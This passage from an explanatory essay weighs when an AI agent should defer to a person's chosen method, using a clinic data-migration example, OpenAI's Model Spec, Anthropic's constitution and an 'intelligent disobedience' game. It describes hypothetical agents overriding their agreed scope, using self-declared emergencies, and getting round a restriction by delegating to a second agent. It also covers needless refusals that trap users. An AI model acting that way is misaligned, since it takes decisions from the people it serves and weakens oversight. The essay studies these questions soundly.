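日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news site's comparison with the August 2026 version, doesn't mention any change to the scope rule, though its wording may still have changed. It does report that OpenAI moved a closely related rule about side effects from root level to user level. Under the revised rule, the model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user much more than the request naturally implies, or that harm others beyond what social norms allow.

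Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports the AI model Opus's opinion that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. The manager can now waive the protection if she finds it a nuisance, which is itself a use of her control over means. But under the 2025 definitions, developers can also set aside user-level rules, so the company that supplies her agent could waive it for her.

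OpenAI added a root-level rule on human oversight in the same revision. According to 日本時事新聞, it requires the model to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, pause or stop it, because its judgement can be wrong even when it is confident. Mowshowitz welcomes this rule and notes a new ban on getting round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. Under that ban, an agent that had to use the import tool couldn't have a second agent make the direct copy.

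His main criticism of the revision is that many of its examples, he argues, have answers that several considerations already settle, so neither the model nor the reader learns what to do in a difficult case. An example that 日本時事新聞 describes arguably has this fault. A user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering the cake straight away and refusing outright as violations. The assistant should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. Asking takes almost no effort here, and the user's own instructions conflict, so the assistant would ask under nearly any sensible rule. The clinic at p = 0.99, with a manager who can't reply until morning, would be a better test.

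The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 covers a case much like the clinic's. If someone asks Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, it can voice its concerns but should still try to fix the bug that way. Anthropic presents this as respect for people's right to make decisions within their own purview. On long autonomous tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid needless waiting, for example by keeping its choices clear and reversible, and to treat the moment before a destructive action as the best time to pause for confirmation.

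Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Both approaches would have the agent at the clinic say that a direct copy is faster, then import in batches if the manager still wanted that. The bug passage applies to any method a person requests, even without an agreed scope, but it relies more on Claude's judgement than OpenAI's "No exceptions apply" does. Both companies are describing the behaviour they want, and OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

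### When refusing a method prevents harm

A requested method can also be dangerous in a way the person can't see. A guide dog may refuse its visually impaired handler's command to step into a crosswalk when obeying would put the handler in danger. Researchers call this *intelligent disobedience*.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models intelligent disobedience as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader proposes an action that may reach the goal, harm the leader, or do neither. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal but can't tell harmful actions from those that do neither. The follower can tell all three kinds apart. If the follower obeys, the action goes ahead. If it disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes again.

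The leader scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower scores 1 for blocking a harmful action and −1 for blocking a harmless one. Its best policy is to block every harmful action and obey all the others, even those that bring the leader no closer to the goal. It needs no reward for reaching the goal, so a developer could build this follower without telling it what the leader is trying to achieve.

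An agent with this policy would import the manager's records in batches, because that method is slow but not harmful. It would refuse to run the eighth batch if it found that the import tool had started putting allergies in the wrong field. The game therefore doesn't support overriding a method just because another is faster.

Even when the method is harmful, the follower can only block it and can't carry out an action of its own choosing, although Hornig and Mirsky mention allowing this as a possible extension. After the agent refuses the eighth batch, the manager loses one option but still decides whether to repair the tool, have staff retype the records, or allow a direct copy.

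A follower that can only refuse may keep the leader from reaching the goal. Hornig and Mirsky define a *safety trap* as a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and no harmless action leads out. The follower scores a point there each time it blocks a harmful action, even though the leader never reaches the goal. An agent that earned credit for every faulty import it stopped might similarly have no incentive to get the records moved.

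The leader can avoid a trap if it keeps proposing an action that reaches the goal whenever one is available, since the follower loses a point each time it refuses. Hornig and Mirsky show that if the goal is reachable from the start, the best play by both sides reaches it in finite time. Persistence works here because of the penalty for refusing, so developers who reward an agent for catching problems should also penalise needless refusals.

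The follower in the game always knows what is harmful, but a real agent can only estimate this. In a version of the game designed for reinforcement learning, the follower also loses a point if it lets a harmful action through. A follower that puts the chance of harm at h would expect 2h − 1 from refusing and −h from obeying, so it should refuse when h is above one third. If a missed allergy error were 99 times as bad as a needless stop, with no extra reward for catching one, the agent should refuse whenever the chance of an error was above 1%. Many of its refusals would be false alarms, and the manager might start to ignore them.

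Refusing also has to be safe. Hornig and Mirsky assume that the environment doesn't change, so a leader whose proposal the follower blocks is no worse off than before. They acknowledge that real environments change and that faulty AI systems may let harmful actions through. When a handler is already halfway across a road, standing still can be dangerous, so a guide dog has to do more than refuse to move.

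### Approval fatigue, delay and emergencies

Asking for approval protects people only if they read the questions. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI warns against scopes so narrow that users must repeatedly confirm trivial actions, because they could get into the habit of approving everything.

The calculation from the start of this section can include the habit. Let q be the share of questions that the manager reads, and suppose she approves the rest unseen. A question then prevents a loss only when she reads it, so asking beats overriding only if

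q(1 − p)L > c

For asking to be worthwhile, she needs to read 8% of the questions at p = 0.5 and 40% at p = 0.9. A trivial question takes only a few seconds, but it makes her less likely to read the important ones. The agent should therefore ask only when it is unsure what she wants or when a mistake would be serious. Cornelißen gives an example from the revised Spec, in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed.

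Deference needn't produce many questions, because an agent needs no permission to use the method it was told to use. It has reason to ask only when it wants to use a different one. If it keeps thinking of improvements too small to be worth an interruption, it should use the requested method and mention them when the job is over.

Asking often causes little delay because the agent can keep using the requested method while it waits. If it asks about the direct copy at six in the evening and the manager replies at nine the next morning, it doesn't have to stop work for those 15 hours. It can import the first batch that evening, which she would have to check in the morning anyway, and switch to the direct copy if she agrees. A question causes a long delay mainly when the requested method is unavailable, for example because the import tool won't start.

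Complying causes the longer delay, since the batches take two days and the copy takes an hour. The manager may think her checks are worth the wait, but the delay may also affect other people. If doctors can't see some patients' records during the move, the agent should mention this when it objects, because the manager may not have thought of it.

In an emergency, there may be no time to ask. Suppose the disk holding the old database starts failing at 2 a.m., with 2,600 records still on it, and the manager doesn't answer. The agent can only comply or override, and overriding is better on average when p is above L/(g + L). If saving the records is worth 100 points and an unwelcome override still loses 5, that threshold is about 5%. Almost anyone would want the agent to save the records. But if its agreed scope covered only the import tool and the batches, it would have to leave them on the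 failing disk under a strict reading of the 2025 scope rule.

An exception for emergencies has a weakness, because the agent decides what counts as one. Suppose one job in 1,000 is a real emergency, and the agent recognises all of these but also sees an emergency in 1% of ordinary jobs. About ten of every 11 emergencies it declares will then be false alarms. If the agent may choose its own method whenever it declares an emergency, the exception will mostly apply to jobs where the requested method was working.

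A narrower exception would allow only holding actions, steps that prevent a loss and leave the decision for later. The agent could save the 2,600 records to a backup disk and leave the new system alone. In the morning, the manager would find her records safe and could still check the remaining batches. Copying the records directly into the new system would also save them, but it would skip her checks, and the failing disk is no reason to skip them. If the alarm were false, she would have an unnecessary backup.

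### Comparing the remedies

Developers can reduce these costs in several ways, each of which changes a different part of the calculation.

| Remedy | Effect on the calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a scope in advance | Spreads the cost of one question over many decisions | Misses choices that nobody foresaw |
| Taking reversible steps | Lowers L | Makes overriding look more attractive |
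| Objecting, then complying | Secures some of the gain without a wait | Loses the gain if she doesn't read the objection |
| Disclosing an override promptly | Lowers L and improves later estimates of p | Comes after the agent has chosen |

A scope agreement asks the manager for her decisions once, before work starts, when she is more likely to pay attention. OpenAI suggests in the 2025 Spec that developers record scopes in a semi-structured form, with fields for such things as allowed tools, a latest time and a maximum cost, so that software can enforce them and people can audit them. Every scope must also include a time limit after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new one, and any other agents it uses must work within the same scope. The clinic's might read as follows:

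- **Tool:** the vendor's import tool, and no other route into the new database
- **Checks:** at most 200 records per batch, then wait for approval
- **The agent may decide:** the order of records, file names, retries and smaller batches
- **Emergencies:** the agent may back up records but not import them
- **Time limit:** Friday at 6 p.m.

This gives the agent freedom over the details she doesn't care about and makes her decision about the batches explicit. It also removes most reasons to interrupt her.

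But the person may not have chosen everything in a scope. In OpenAI's example of a scope agreement, a user wants an assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant asks the user to confirm a plan that includes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, neither of which the user had mentioned. Asking is better than guessing silently, but someone in a hurry may approve the figures without considering them. The manager could start with a narrow scope and widen it as the agent's proposals prove sound, much as a trial period of obedience tests an agent's model of a person before the agent relies on it.

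Reversible steps limit the damage from a mistake. OpenAI's 2025 guidance favours actions the assistant can easily undo over those the user would have to repair, and suggests backups and trial runs before anything irreversible. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to archive them instead, so that the user can recover any removed by mistake, and waits for an answer. Archiving departs from the requested method, but proposing it first leaves the choice with the user.

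Without that question, reversibility can weaken a person's control. Suppose a good backup reduces L from 5 to 0.5. At p = 0.9, overriding is then worth 2.65 and asking is still worth 2.5, so an agent that would have asked now makes the copy. The agent can justify this by saying that the manager can restore the old system, but restoring it takes her time, and she can only do it if she knows about the copy. OpenAI's 2025 Spec applies its guidance on reversible steps within the agreed scope, so that guidance can't justify going beyond the scope.

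Objecting and then complying works well at the clinic because the work is slow. If the agent says at the start that a direct copy would take an hour, the manager can switch after any batch, and even after ten batches she would save about a day. The agent can start without waiting for her answer, and she still gets her batches if she never sees the message. A job that takes a few seconds would finish before the person could respond to an objection, so the agent should ask before starting if the possible gain justifies the interruption.

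An objection can also become pressure if the agent keeps repeating it. In Yang's experiment, some of the people who had to repeat an instruction to get their letter may have given up. The agent can avoid this by objecting once, clearly, and then doing the work the person asked for. It should object again only if it learns something new, such as a fault that makes the batches less safe than she thinks.

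Prompt disclosure applies when an override has already begun because of an emergency, a misunderstanding or a failure of the other safeguards. If the agent reports the override at the start of a one-hour copying job, the manager has an hour to stop it, instead of only being able to make repairs afterward. Even a late report is better than silence, since she can check the records and restrict the agent's access before the next job.

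She and the agent's developers also need disclosure to test whether the agent's confidence is justified. If it overrides her 100 times at p = 0.99, its estimates imply that she will object about once. If it reports every override and she objects to ten, anyone who reads the record can see that its estimates are too high and that it should have been asking her.
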